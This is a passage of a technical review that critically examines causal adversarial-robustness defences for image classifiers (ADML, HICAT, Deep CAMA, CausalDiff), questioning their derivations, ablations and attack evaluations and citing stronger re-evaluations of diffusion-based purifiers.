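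### The perturbation as the treatment

ADML avoids the problem of listing subtle patterns by using the whole clean image x as the covariate. The treatment is the perturbation t, the classifier f serves as the model of the outcome, and the PGD attack serves as the model of the treatment. Lee and colleagues expand the network's output around the clean image:

f(x + t) = f(x) + θ · (t, t², …)

Here θ stands for the coefficients of a Taylor series, computed from the network's derivatives at x. It measures how steeply the output changes as the perturbation grows. It differs from image to image, unlike the θ in the economists' equations, which is a single number for the whole population.

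Lee and colleagues count a perturbation as a treatment only if it makes the network misclassify the image. This is a sensible way to choose training examples, but it biases estimates of the treatment's effect because it selects cases by their outcome.

To get from θ to a training loss, they start from a standard formula for the average outcome under an intervention:

E[y | do(t)] = average of [ f(x + t) + (y − f(x + t)) / p(t|x) ]

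The first part is the model's prediction. The second corrects the model's errors and gives more weight to treatments that were unlikely for the case in question. Taking the derivative with respect to t, with y and p held fixed, gives

θ̂ = average of [ −(1/p(t|x) − 1) · ∂f(x + t)/∂t ]

The factor 1/p − 1 is hard to justify as part of a causal effect. It appears only because y is held fixed in the derivative while f changes with t. If y is the network's own prediction, it equals f(x + t), so the correction is zero and the effect is the slope of f. If y is the correct label, no perturbation changes it, so the effect is zero.

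The probability that an image receives a particular perturbation, p(t|x), is hard to compute, so Lee and colleagues replace it with the network's confidence in the wrong class it chooses under attack. They reason that higher confidence makes a successful perturbation more likely. However, this confidence measures how the network responded to the perturbation rather than how likely the image was to receive it.

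Minimising θ̂ directly would also be expensive, since a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 derivatives per image. ADML therefore uses a weighted classification loss on the successfully attacked images:

τ · L(f(x + t), y) + L(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1

If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.5, τ is 1, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. With ten classes, the winning class has a probability of at least 0.1, so τ cannot exceed 9. ADML thus gives more weight to images that the attack only just flipped and little to those that the network gets confidently wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises confident errors more heavily. With two classes, raising the wrong class's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the unweighted loss from 0.69 to 2.30 but reduces the weighted loss from 0.69 to 0.26.

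ADML starts with an adversarially trained network and trains it for ten more epochs. In each step, the trainer attacks a batch of images with PGD and splits the batch in half. It applies the usual adversarial-training loss to one half. It applies the weighted loss to the other half, keeping only the images on which the attack succeeded. Both halves update the same network. Double machine learning splits the data so that the models are fitted on different data from those used for the estimate. ADML's network has already trained on all of these images, so its split only determines which loss an image receives in a given step.

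### ADML's results

Lee and colleagues added ADML to standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AWP. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results before and after adding ADML, at a budget of 8/255. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer.

| Network and training | Clean | 30-step PGD | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 78.8 → 80.9% | 48.1 → 61.7% | 46.3 → 54.5% | 1.8 → 7.2 |
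| ResNet-18, standard | 83.1 → 84.5% | 51.9 → 60.8% | 49.5 → 55.6% | 2.4 → 5.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 86.7 → 87.5% | 53.4 → 60.7% | 51.2 → 55.8% | 2.2 → 4.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, AWP | 85.9 → 88.2% | 58.9 → 67.4% | 56.8 → 63.1% | 2.1 → 4.3 |
| ViT-S/16, AWP | 84.9 → 88.0% | 52.3 → 54.3% | 49.9 → 49.5% | 2.4 → 4.8 |

Across four convolutional networks and all four training methods, ADML raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 to 8.6 points, much more than CAFE did. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose in all 16 cases, but it often fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For example, it fell from 61.9% to 58.9% for WideResNet-28-10 with standard training on CIFAR-100. ADML also improved networks trained with large numbers of generated images, and the best of these networks went from 64.0% to 70.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. These gains are surprisingly large for ten epochs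 at a low learning rate.

The ablations show how much depends on the choice of images and on the split. The figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Variant | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.3% | 49.5% |
| ADML | 54.4% | 55.6% |
| ADML with all attacked images | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| ADML with only the failed attacks | 45.8% | 49.1% |
| ADML without the split | 49.4% | 51.0% |

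Most of the gain comes from restricting the extra loss to successful attacks. On ResNet-18, the variant that uses all attacked images is no better than standard training. Performance drops by about five points without the split, which Lee and colleagues present as support for double machine learning. But both halves train the same network, so the benefit must come from something other than an unbiased estimate, perhaps from how the split balances the two losses. The main ablations don't replace τ with a constant. Doing so would be the most useful test of the causal derivation, since τ is the only part of the loss that comes from it.

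Lee and colleagues also report that ADML shrinks the causal parameter, θ̂. For ResNet-18, its average size under ADML was 67% of its value under standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny ImageNet. Despite this difference, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about six points on both datasets, so the size of θ̂ is a poor guide to robustness. By its formula, θ̂ also shrinks when the network becomes more confident in its mistakes or when its gradients flatten, and neither makes the network more robust.

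### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

ADML's gains are consistently larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. On VGG-16 with standard training, it added 13.6 points of accuracy under PGD and 8.2 under AutoAttack, which widened the gap between the two accuracies from 1.8 to 7.2 points. With AWP on the small vision transformer, accuracy rose two points under PGD but fell slightly under AutoAttack.

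*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) points out that testing adversarially trained networks with PGD overestimates their robustness, because PGD was already used in their training. Some gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is therefore normal, but it was only about two points for the networks without ADML. Nearly all of ADML's extra gap appears once the attack adjusts its step size automatically. Auto-PGD, one of the improved forms of PGD in AutoAttack, reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 61.7% to 55.0% with ADML, but only from 48.1% to 46.4% without it. The rest of AutoAttack lowered accuracy by just another half point. ADML therefore seems to make it harder for PGD with a fixed step size to increase the loss, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

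There is a precedent in an earlier method that also reweighted training images by how they fared under PGD. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which assumes that a network has limited capacity and should spend it on images near the boundary between classes. It counts κ, the number of PGD steps that an image withstands out of a maximum K, and gives the image the weight

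w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K)))

With λ = 0, an image misclassified from the start gets a weight of almost 1, one that withstands half the attack steps gets 0.5, and one that withstands all of them gets less than 0.0001. GAIRAT raised a wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%.

In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with more attacks. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD from 51.16% to 56.29% but lowered it from 49.74% to 45.77% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and from 48.57% to 32.57% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT had given about four fifths of the training images weights below 0.2. Gao and colleagues found that different attacks threaten different images, so an image that seems safe under PGD may still need attention during training.

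Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed the problem with a very small change to PGD. They multiplied the network's logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, by ten while computing the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, while the same change made PGD less effective against standard adversarial training. Running PGD for 200 steps without this change had barely affected GAIRAT. GAIRAT's inventors had conceded that it does not do equally well against all attacks.

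ADML shares GAIRAT's risk because it also uses PGD to choose which images get extra weight, but it is less extreme. Half of each batch still receives the ordinary loss, so no image drops out of training. ADML also puts the least weight on the images that the network gets most confidently wrong, whereas GAIRAT puts the most weight on images misclassified within the first few PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT did far worse than standard training, while ADML kept 60% of its PGD gain on VGG-16 and 74% on WideResNet-28-10 with AWP.

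The gap is good evidence that PGD overstates ADML's benefit, but it doesn't show that the remaining benefit is illusory. ADML's accuracy under AutoAttack could still overstate its robustness. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents an attack that succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on some others, for every robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet model in its comparison. Lee and colleagues used only standard attacks, and no one seems to have tested ADML independently. Scaling the logits and restarting PGD from many points would be easy first checks.

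### HICAT: backgrounds that help and backgrounds that mislead

ADML changes how much each image counts in training, regardless of what the image shows. HICAT (High-Confidence Causally Aligned Training) is meant to control which part of the image the network uses. It builds on Dong and colleagues' inverse adversarial examples, which raise the network's confidence. Luo and colleagues had found that these examples draw the network's attention to the background.

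DHAT, their earlier method from 2025, dealt with this by subtracting the background's whole contribution from the training target. They now consider this too crude. They took 50 photographs from each ImageNet class, removed the backgrounds with SAM, a model that outlines objects, and measured how accuracy changed. It fell considerably for some classes but hardly changed or rose for others. For instance, a snowy road helps a network recognise a snowplough, but the room around a sewing machine may only make the machine harder to recognise.

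HICAT therefore uses the word "causal" more loosely than Tang and colleagues do. Snow doesn't make a vehicle a snowplough, so a classifier that had learned only P(Y|do(X)) should presumably ignore it. HICAT keeps such background cues because they improve predictions. It is also unclear whether these cues are safe to use, since an attacker can perturb the snow within the same budget as the plough.

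### Measuring the background

HICAT first estimates whether the background of each training image helps. A technique called Grad-CAM highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction of a separate, already robust network. HICAT treats these regions as the object and replaces them with random noise, which gives a background-only image x′. It then compares the probabilities that another network, the proxy, assigns to the correct class y with and without the object:

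s₊ = max(0, p(y|x) − p(y|x′))

s₋ = max(0, p(y|x′) − p(y|x))

b = (s₊ − s₋) / (s₊ + s₋ + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Luo and colleagues read a positive b as a helpful or neutral background and a negative b as a misleading one. Because computing b for every image at every step would be slow, they train a small network to predict it beforehand, using 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its predictions correlated with the computed scores at 0.89.

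Because s₊ and s₋ can never both be positive, the score b is nearly always close to +1 or −1, however small the difference between the two probabilities. For example, b is about +1 whether the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.20 or 0.90 and 0.85. The score therefore shows which probability is larger, but not by how much.

A more serious problem is that b measures the effect of removing the object, which is weak evidence about the effect of the background. For a photograph of a tortoise beside blue water, the network might give "tortoise" a probability of 0.4 for the whole picture, 0.05 for the water alone and 0.9 for the animal alone. The water misleads the network, but b is still about +1 because the probability falls even further when the tortoise is removed. Finding out whether a background helps requires removing the background, as Luo and colleagues did in their own test with ImageNet classes.

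### Correcting the target

HICAT turns the predicted score b̂ into a weight between 0 and 1 and uses it to correct the logits z of the inverse adversarial example:

w = (1 − b̂)/2

z* = z − w · z_B

Here z_B are the logits for that example's background alone. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle gets logits of 5 for "sea turtle" and 1 for "tortoise", and the water alone gets 2 and 0. With w = 1, the corrected logits are 3 and 1, and the target's confidence in "sea turtle" falls from 98% to 88%. With w = 0, it stays at 98%. A KL penalty then pulls the network's prediction for the attacked image towards this target.

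The subtraction assumes that the object and background contribute separately to the logits, which is at best approximately true of a deep network. Cutting out the object also leaves its outline, so the remaining background may still reveal its shape.

A further term is meant to keep object and background apart. It splits z into a part that points in the same direction as z_B and a remainder at right angles to it, and rewards a long remainder:

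L_orth = −(1 − |b̂|) · ‖z − projection of z onto z_B‖

The reward is strongest when b̂ is near zero, meaning that the background's role is unclear. In the turtle example, the projection of (5, 1) onto (2, 0) is (5, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1), which is the score for "tortoise". The network could lengthen the remainder by raising that score, although the picture shows a sea turtle. Making lists of class scores perpendicular does not separate visual features, particularly when the object and its background indicate the same class.

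The network can also lengthen the remainder by making all its logits larger. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument holds only if something limits the overall size of the logits, and they rely on the other loss terms to do this. Large logits can weaken PGD, as the test of GAIRAT showed, though AutoAttack includes a loss that scaling the logits doesn't affect.

### HICAT's results

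Luo and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with several methods on three datasets. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Dong and colleagues' method | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.94 / 52.17% | 83.95 / 53.10% | 85.92 / 54.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 57.65 / 29.03% | 59.14 / 30.17% | 62.38 / 31.24% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.64 / 40.18% | 65.90 / 41.70% | 67.12 / 42.85% |

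HICAT improves on DHAT by 1.1 to 1.5 points under AutoAttack and by 1.2 to 3.2 points on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its lead over DHAT is the same under 20-step PGD as under AutoAttack, unlike ADML's gap, which widens. HICAT also overfits less than the other methods. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 2.86 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 3.51 points for DHAT and 7.92 for the method of Dong and colleagues.

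Two experiments support the idea that backgrounds matter. Replacing the Grad-CAM masks with SAM's more precise ones raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56% to 56.10%. When the inverse perturbations grew to 16/255, which should strengthen misleading backgrounds, Dong and colleagues' method dropped to around 40%, while HICAT stayed above 52%.

The ablations are less informative about the bias score. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with a fixed w of 0.5, 53.73% with one score per class, and 54.56% with one score per image. Adapting to the image therefore seems to help, but perhaps mainly because it turns the corrections off where they would do harm, which is not the intended reason. Removing the object lowers the probability of the correct class for most images, so most scores should be close to +1. For those images, HICAT subtracts almost nothing and also switches off the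 orthogonality term.

In a second set of ablations on ResNet-18, the complete method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.21% to 50.25%. One run included the bias estimator but neither of the two loss terms through which it acts, so the estimator could not have influenced training. Accuracy still rose to 48.70%. This half-point difference may be chance variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as the 0.6-point gain from adding the estimator to either loss term.

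Luo and colleagues also tested attacks with up to 500 steps, budgets of up to 24/255 and adversarial examples made for other networks. HICAT still outperformed the methods they compared it with, but none of these attacks was designed specifically against it. An adaptive attack could, for example, target images whose backgrounds HICAT had wrongly scored as helpful.

Some of the published numbers are also suspiciously regular. Under AutoAttack, the method of Dong and colleagues scores 1.50 points higher than MART, DHAT scores 0.93 points higher than that method, and HICAT scores 1.46 points higher than DHAT. These three gaps are exactly the same on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. In an experiment with generated training images, each of the seven competing methods scored exactly 2.50 points higher on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 than with ResNet-18. For two of the network pairs in the transfer tests,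 the method of Dong and colleagues beat MART by exactly 1.80 points under all six attacks. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce such patterns, so HICAT's lead of one or two points needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

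## Deep CAMA and CausalDiff: generative models that separate the perturbation from the content

HICAT and the other methods so far train a network to map an image directly to its label. Deep CAMA (2020) and CausalDiff (2024), which don't need adversarial training, instead model how an image arises from its causes, such as the object it shows and the style of the picture. To classify an image, they infer these causes from the pixels and base the label on the content.

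### Deep CAMA's graph

In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) give the image X three causes. For handwritten digits, the label Y is the digit, Z is the style of the handwriting, and M is any later manipulation, such as shifting or rotating the picture. The arrow runs from Y to X because the digit someone meant to write determines the pixels, whereas Tang and colleagues drew it from X to Y.

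In this account, a valid attack is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. It doesn't change how digits and handwriting produce an image, so a model that has learned those two mechanisms separately should only need to infer M.

Deep CAMA uses Bayes' rule to turn this model into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) / p(x)

If 3s and 8s are equally common and the model calculates that an image is three times as likely to arise from a 3 as from an 8, it gives "3" a probability of 75%. To calculate p(x|y), it needs values for the unknown manipulation m and style z. One network infers m from the image, and another infers z from the image, m and a candidate label. A third network, the decoder, uses the label, z and m to calculate how likely the image is. Deep CAMA repeats this for every label and compares the results.

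For training on unaltered images, Zhang, Zhang and Li set m to zero, which they write as do(m = 0), and maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of each image and its label:

average over z of log [ p(x|y, z, m = 0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z|x, y, m = 0) ]

The network draws z from the distribution q. The bound is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from its label and an ordinary style. Because no arrow points into M, do(m = 0) is equivalent to conditioning on m = 0. In practice, the intervention just means treating these images as unaltered.

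The model can also be trained on altered images, using a second bound in which m is free. If the trainer knows how an image was altered, they can fix m at a value m₀ for that intervention. In their experiments, Zhang, Zhang and Li marked the images only as altered, and the model inferred m.

Deep CAMA can also adapt after training. Given unlabelled test images, it fine-tunes only the parts of the network that deal with M and leaves the parts for Y and Z fixed.

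### Shifted digits and attacked digits

On MNIST, training on vertically shifted digits made an ordinary network worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones, but it didn't have this effect on Deep CAMA. When Zhang, Zhang and Li used Deep CAMA to redraw shifted digits with m = 0, it moved them back to the centre without changing which digit they showed, so M had captured the shift.

Most of the benefit came from adapting at test time. Without adaptation, a Deep CAMA model trained on unaltered digits was only slightly better than an ordinary network at recognising vertically shifted digits. Adapting to 1% of the shifted test images was enough for the model to learn the shift. Adapting to horizontal shifts also helped with vertical ones, though adapting to vertical shifts made no difference to horizontal ones.

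A further experiment, on artificial measurements with a known causal structure, showed that the choice of graph affected robustness. Zhang, Zhang and Li deliberately gave the model a wrong graph by swapping effects of the label with other causes of those effects. Swapping one pair did little harm, but robustness fell sharply as they swapped more. Few papers on causal defences include such a test.

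The evidence on adversarial examples is weaker. Deep CAMA was much more accurate than an ordinary network under FGSM and PGD on MNIST, and adaptation added another 20 to 40 percentage points. But the model adapted to the whole set of attacked test images, which a defender facing a single altered image would not have. The attacks also appear to have targeted the model before it adapted, since Zhang, Zhang and Li compare accuracy on the adversarial examples before and after adaptation.

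The theory does not cover these attacks, because M is independent of the label in the graph, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation using both the label and the network. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes gradient-based attacks and leave them to future work.

The generative models of the time also did poorly on natural photographs, classifying fewer than half of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Zhang, Zhang and Li therefore tested only aeroplanes against frogs, where Deep CAMA had a clean accuracy of 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later reported that Deep CAMA's accuracy on all ten classes was 32.19% on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack.

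### CausalDiff's two kinds of factor

CausalDiff replaces the weak image generator with a diffusion model. During training, a diffusion model receives an image x with random noise ε added and learns to predict that noise. The timestep t sets the amount of noise. A trained model predicts noise well on images that resemble its training data, so its prediction error roughly measures how unlikely an image is.

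Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that two hidden factors produce the image. S contains the features that determine the label, such as a horse's eyes, ears and mouth. Z contains everything else, such as the colour of its coat and the background. Both cause X, but only S causes the label Y. The diffusion model receives s and z as extra inputs, which alter its internal features h:

h_new = a(z) · h + b(s)

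Z can therefore only rescale the features, while S can shift them.

Unlike Deep CAMA, CausalDiff has no separate variable for the perturbation. It assumes that the perturbation will end up in Z, along with the other features that do not determine the label. But the model trains only on unattacked images, so training does not teach it to put perturbations there.

### The training objective

The training objective extends the information bottleneck behind CausalIB to two factors. It starts from the information that S and Z together carry about the image and label, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues break down into four terms:

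I(S,Z; X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S,Z; X) − I(X;Y) − I(S;Z)

The last term, −I(S;Z), is meant to separate S from Z, but it does not belong in this equation. Suppose S and Z are the same coin toss, X records it and Y equals S. The left side is then 1 bit, while the right side is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 with the last term and 1 without it. The derivation treats S and Z as independent in one place but not in another, and if they were independent, the term would be zero. Penalising overlap between S and Z may still be useful, but the penalty does not follow from the theory.

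Zhang, Chen and colleagues drop I(X;Y), which training cannot change, and add a limit on how much S and Z may reveal about the image. Replacing each quantity with a bound gives the loss:

L = α · ‖predicted noise − ε‖² + γ · L_cross-entropy + η · Î(S;Z) + λ · KL

Î(S;Z) is an estimated upper bound on the overlap between the factors. The KL term keeps both factors close to a standard normal distribution, as in CausalIB. The weights are α = 1, γ = λ = 0.01 and η = 0.00001.

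The overlap penalty seems to help. With one stage of the defence switched off, accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.14% with the penalty and 65.04% without it, a difference of 21 images out of 512. A larger η made the diffusion model collapse.

But the penalty does not distinguish causal features from those that merely correlate with the label. If most sea turtles in the training set appear in blue water, the water helps to predict the label, so the cross-entropy term favours including it in S. Storing the water in Z would make Z informative about S, which the overlap penalty discourages. Both terms therefore push a spurious background into S, which is supposed to contain only the essential features. In the paper's plots, S clusters by class and Z shows no relation to class, but we would expect the same pattern whether S encoded the turtles or the water.

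In the paper's experiment on artificial data, Zhang, Chen and colleagues drew s and z independently, computed the label from s alone and mixed the two factors to make x. Under PGD with a very large budget, the model with separate factors had 71.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for one with a single combined factor. But z had no correlation with the label, so the experiment does not test whether separating the factors helps a model resist spurious features.

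### Classifying an attacked image

CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages:

1. Purification takes five gradient steps that change the pixels so that the diffusion model finds the image more likely. Each step adds random noise from one of the 50 least noisy timesteps.
2. Causal factor inference starts with an encoder's estimate of s and z. It then takes ten gradient steps to find values that help the diffusion model predict noise in the purified image.
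3. A small classifier predicts the label from s alone.

The second stage takes up most of the several seconds needed for each image, but it appears to be necessary. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues skipped the first two stages and classified the encoder's estimate of s directly, clean accuracy was 91.99% but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. The encoder's "label-causing" factor was therefore as easy to attack after training as an ordinary network's features, so any robustness CausalDiff has must come from the optimisation at test time.

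The second stage alone raises accuracy from zero to 69.14%, which is surprising because its learning rate is only 0.00001. Ten steps at that rate should barely move s unless the gradients are very large. If s stays close to the encoder's estimate, images that fool the encoder should also fool the classifier after the second stage, and AutoAttack may have failed to find them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report whether such images transfer.

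### Results against unseen attacks

CausalDiff is not trained on any attacks, so every attack it faces in testing is unseen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They used AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and with an l2 budget of 0.5, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

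| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (l∞) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% | 12.15% |
| DiffPure | 87.50% | 53.12% | 75.59% | 12.89% | 47.20% |
| Likelihood maximisation | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% | 78.06% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
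| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |

DiffPure adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. CausalDiff adapts likelihood maximisation for its first stage. This technique comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), which also introduced the Robust Diffusion Classifier, the strongest baseline here.

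The average favours defences that can handle StAdv. Adversarial training for small pixel changes gives almost no protection against moved pixels, a real weakness that pulls its average far below its l∞ score. But StAdv may not have worked properly against CausalDiff. It reduced the number of correct answers only from 462 to 460, and not at all without purification. An attack with full access that has so little effect has probably failed, as with the Carlini–Wagner attack on CiiV.

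The l∞ result of 83.01% is almost eight points higher than that of the most robust network in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench. Purification followed by a standard classifier, with no causal factors, already reaches 74.61%. An existing purifier with the same type of diffusion model scored 53.32%, and the new one differs mainly in using only the least noisy timesteps. This change brought a larger gain than adding the causal stage did.

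CausalDiff's reported 56.25% on CIFAR-100 comes from a single l∞ test rather than an average. The Robust Diffusion Classifier scored 53.12% on the same test and had much higher clean accuracy (80.47% against 65.62%). All the figures for these two methods are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test used only 128 images. If so, CausalDiff classified four more attacked images correctly than the Robust Diffusion Classifier did.

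CausalDiff's 82.62% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, is the average of three results, 80.86% under each of the two AutoAttack settings and 86.13% on foggy images. The best adversarially trained network averaged 77.69%. Much of CausalDiff's lead comes from fog, which is not an attack. Under the l2 attack, the two models differ by only 0.39 points.

### What the attacker could use

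Zhang, Chen and colleagues state that their white-box attacks computed gradients through all three stages, as such attacks should. But they mention expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random draws (20 in this case), only for a different attack called BPDA. BPDA runs the real purification but replaces its gradient with a simple approximation, usually by treating purification as if it left the image unchanged. For AutoAttack, they list the attacks in the standard version and don't mention averaging. So none of the attacks they report clearly combined full gradients with averaging over the randomness.

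CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy under BPDA with averaging, which is higher than its 83.01% under AutoAttack. The approximate gradient was evidently a poor guide.

Even the full gradients may have lacked second derivatives, which an attacker needs to differentiate through purification and causal factor inference because both work by following a gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu point out in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) that standard software omits these derivatives by default. They found this problem in MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Its published robust accuracy was 92.67%. When it was attacked with correct gradients, a majority vote among 128 purified copies of each image was right for only 25.78% of images, and all 128 copies were classified correctly for only 2.73%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not say whether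 their attacks included the second derivatives.

### Re-evaluations of diffusion-based defences

Other diffusion-based defences have done badly in stronger tests. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed how much depends on the gradient. Purification can take so many steps that storing them all for an exact gradient needs too much memory. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient of a shortened version with fewer denoising steps, averaged it over 20 random draws and ran PGD for 200 steps. The CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 were:

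| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

These three purifiers also score similarly high in CausalDiff's BPDA comparison, so CausalDiff's first place there is weak evidence of its robustness. AutoAttack was also too weak, leaving DiffPure with 63.60%. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against such defences to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness.

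Later measurements of DiffPure agree closely. *ADBM* (2024) used the gradient of the whole purification process and found 45.83%. Kassis and colleagues found 48.05% on 256 images when they purified each attacked image only once.

Testing a random defence once per image may still overstate its robustness, because an attacker can often submit the same image again. Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times. DiffPure was right all ten times for only 17.19% of attacked images, and GDMP for 7.03%. Randomness alone causes some mistakes, so a majority vote over the ten copies is a fairer test. It gave 39.45% for DiffPure and 16.8% for GDMP. Kassis and colleagues also tried a new attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. Against this attack, even a majority vote over 128 copies left DiffPure with only 3.13%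 accuracy and GDMP with 0.39%.

Kassis and colleagues explain these results by noting that the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into producing a purified image that belongs to the wrong class. CausalDiff uses a diffusion model both to clean the image and to infer S, so both steps could have this weakness.

The closest evidence on CausalDiff comes from tests of likelihood maximisation, its first stage. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) attacked likelihood maximisation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. Average accuracy over repeated purifications fell from 87.77% to 40.55% under PGD with averaging, and to 69.57% under BPDA. In CausalDiff's own comparison, likelihood maximisation had kept 71.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at twice that budget. Its true accuracy could be even lower than DiffHammer measured, because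 Kassis and colleagues found errors in DiffHammer's gradients. Correcting them reduced DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy under the DiffHammer attack from 22.66% to 10.16%. None of these figures applies directly to CausalDiff, which uses different timesteps and adds the causal stage, but they make its scores hard to accept without a similar test.

More recent purifiers also score well below CausalDiff under stricter tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) compares purifiers on CIFAR-100 using 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, and reports a best l∞ result of 29.91%. CausalDiff's 56.25% comes from AutoAttack, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

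No one seems to have independently re-tested CausalDiff, although its code is public. The easiest check would be to create adversarial examples for the encoder, which AutoAttack fools every time, and run them through all three stages. A proper adaptive attack would also keep the second derivatives and average over many random draws. A tester could first remove the randomness by fixing the random seed and giving it to the attacker, as *PurSAMERE* (2026) does for other purifiers.

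## Whether these methods estimate a causal effect

All of these defences except HICAT start from a causal graph or a set of causal equations, but they give the attacker's perturbation different roles. In CiiV and CausalIB the perturbation exploits the confounder, in CAFE it produces the instrument, and in ADML it is the treatment. In Deep CAMA it is a separate cause of the image, and in CausalDiff it is expected to fall among the features that do not determine the label.

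| Method | Treatment | Outcome | Confounder | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV | Masked image | Network's prediction | Fragile local patterns | Random mask |
| CausalIB | Internal features | Network's prediction | Style | Random noise |
| CAFE | Features of the attacked image | "Causal features", replaced by the label in training | Non-robust features and other suspects | Change in the features |
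| ADML | Perturbation | Network's prediction or the target class | Clean image | None |
| Deep CAMA | Label | Image | None | None |
| CausalDiff | Content factor S | Label | None | None |

Deep CAMA and CausalDiff do not use the vocabulary of treatments, so their entries are simply a cause and an effect from their graphs.

Two studies can give the same variable different roles without conflicting. Schooling was the treatment in Card's study, but it would be the outcome in a study of why people stay at school. CAFE and ADML are also fairly compatible, since a perturbation can change the features and thereby the prediction.

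CiiV and ADML are harder to reconcile. Tang and colleagues, who proposed CiiV, assume that an imperceptible perturbation leaves P(Y|do(X)) unchanged, so it has no causal effect on Y. Lee and colleagues, who proposed ADML, assume that it does have one, and train the network to reduce it. If Y is the network's prediction, Lee and colleagues are right, because an attacker intervenes on the pixels and the prediction changes. Tang and colleagues' assumption is plausible only if Y is the correct label, but in their graph Y is the prediction.

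CausalDiff and CiiV also disagree about the common cause of the image and the label. In CiiV's graph it is a confounder whose influence the defence should remove, whereas in CausalDiff's graph it is S, the content that the classifier is supposed to use. The image has no effect on the label in CausalDiff's graph, so removing the association that runs through S would leave no association between them for the classifier to use.

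Much of this disagreement comes from the meaning of Y. Both obvious meanings cause problems for an instrument that acts on a finished image, such as CiiV's mask.

### If the outcome is the network's prediction

A trained classifier computes its prediction only from the pixels. Research on explaining models' decisions often starts from this fact. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) treats the prediction as a variable that depends only on the input features, regardless of the unknown process that produced those features. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) notes that a black-box model's output is often a deterministic function of its inputs.

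A confounder C can therefore influence the prediction only by changing the pixels. Once the pixels are fixed, P(y|x, c) is the same for every c, and the two weighted sums that distinguish P(y|x) from P(y|do(x)) become equal:

P(y|x) = P(y|do(x))

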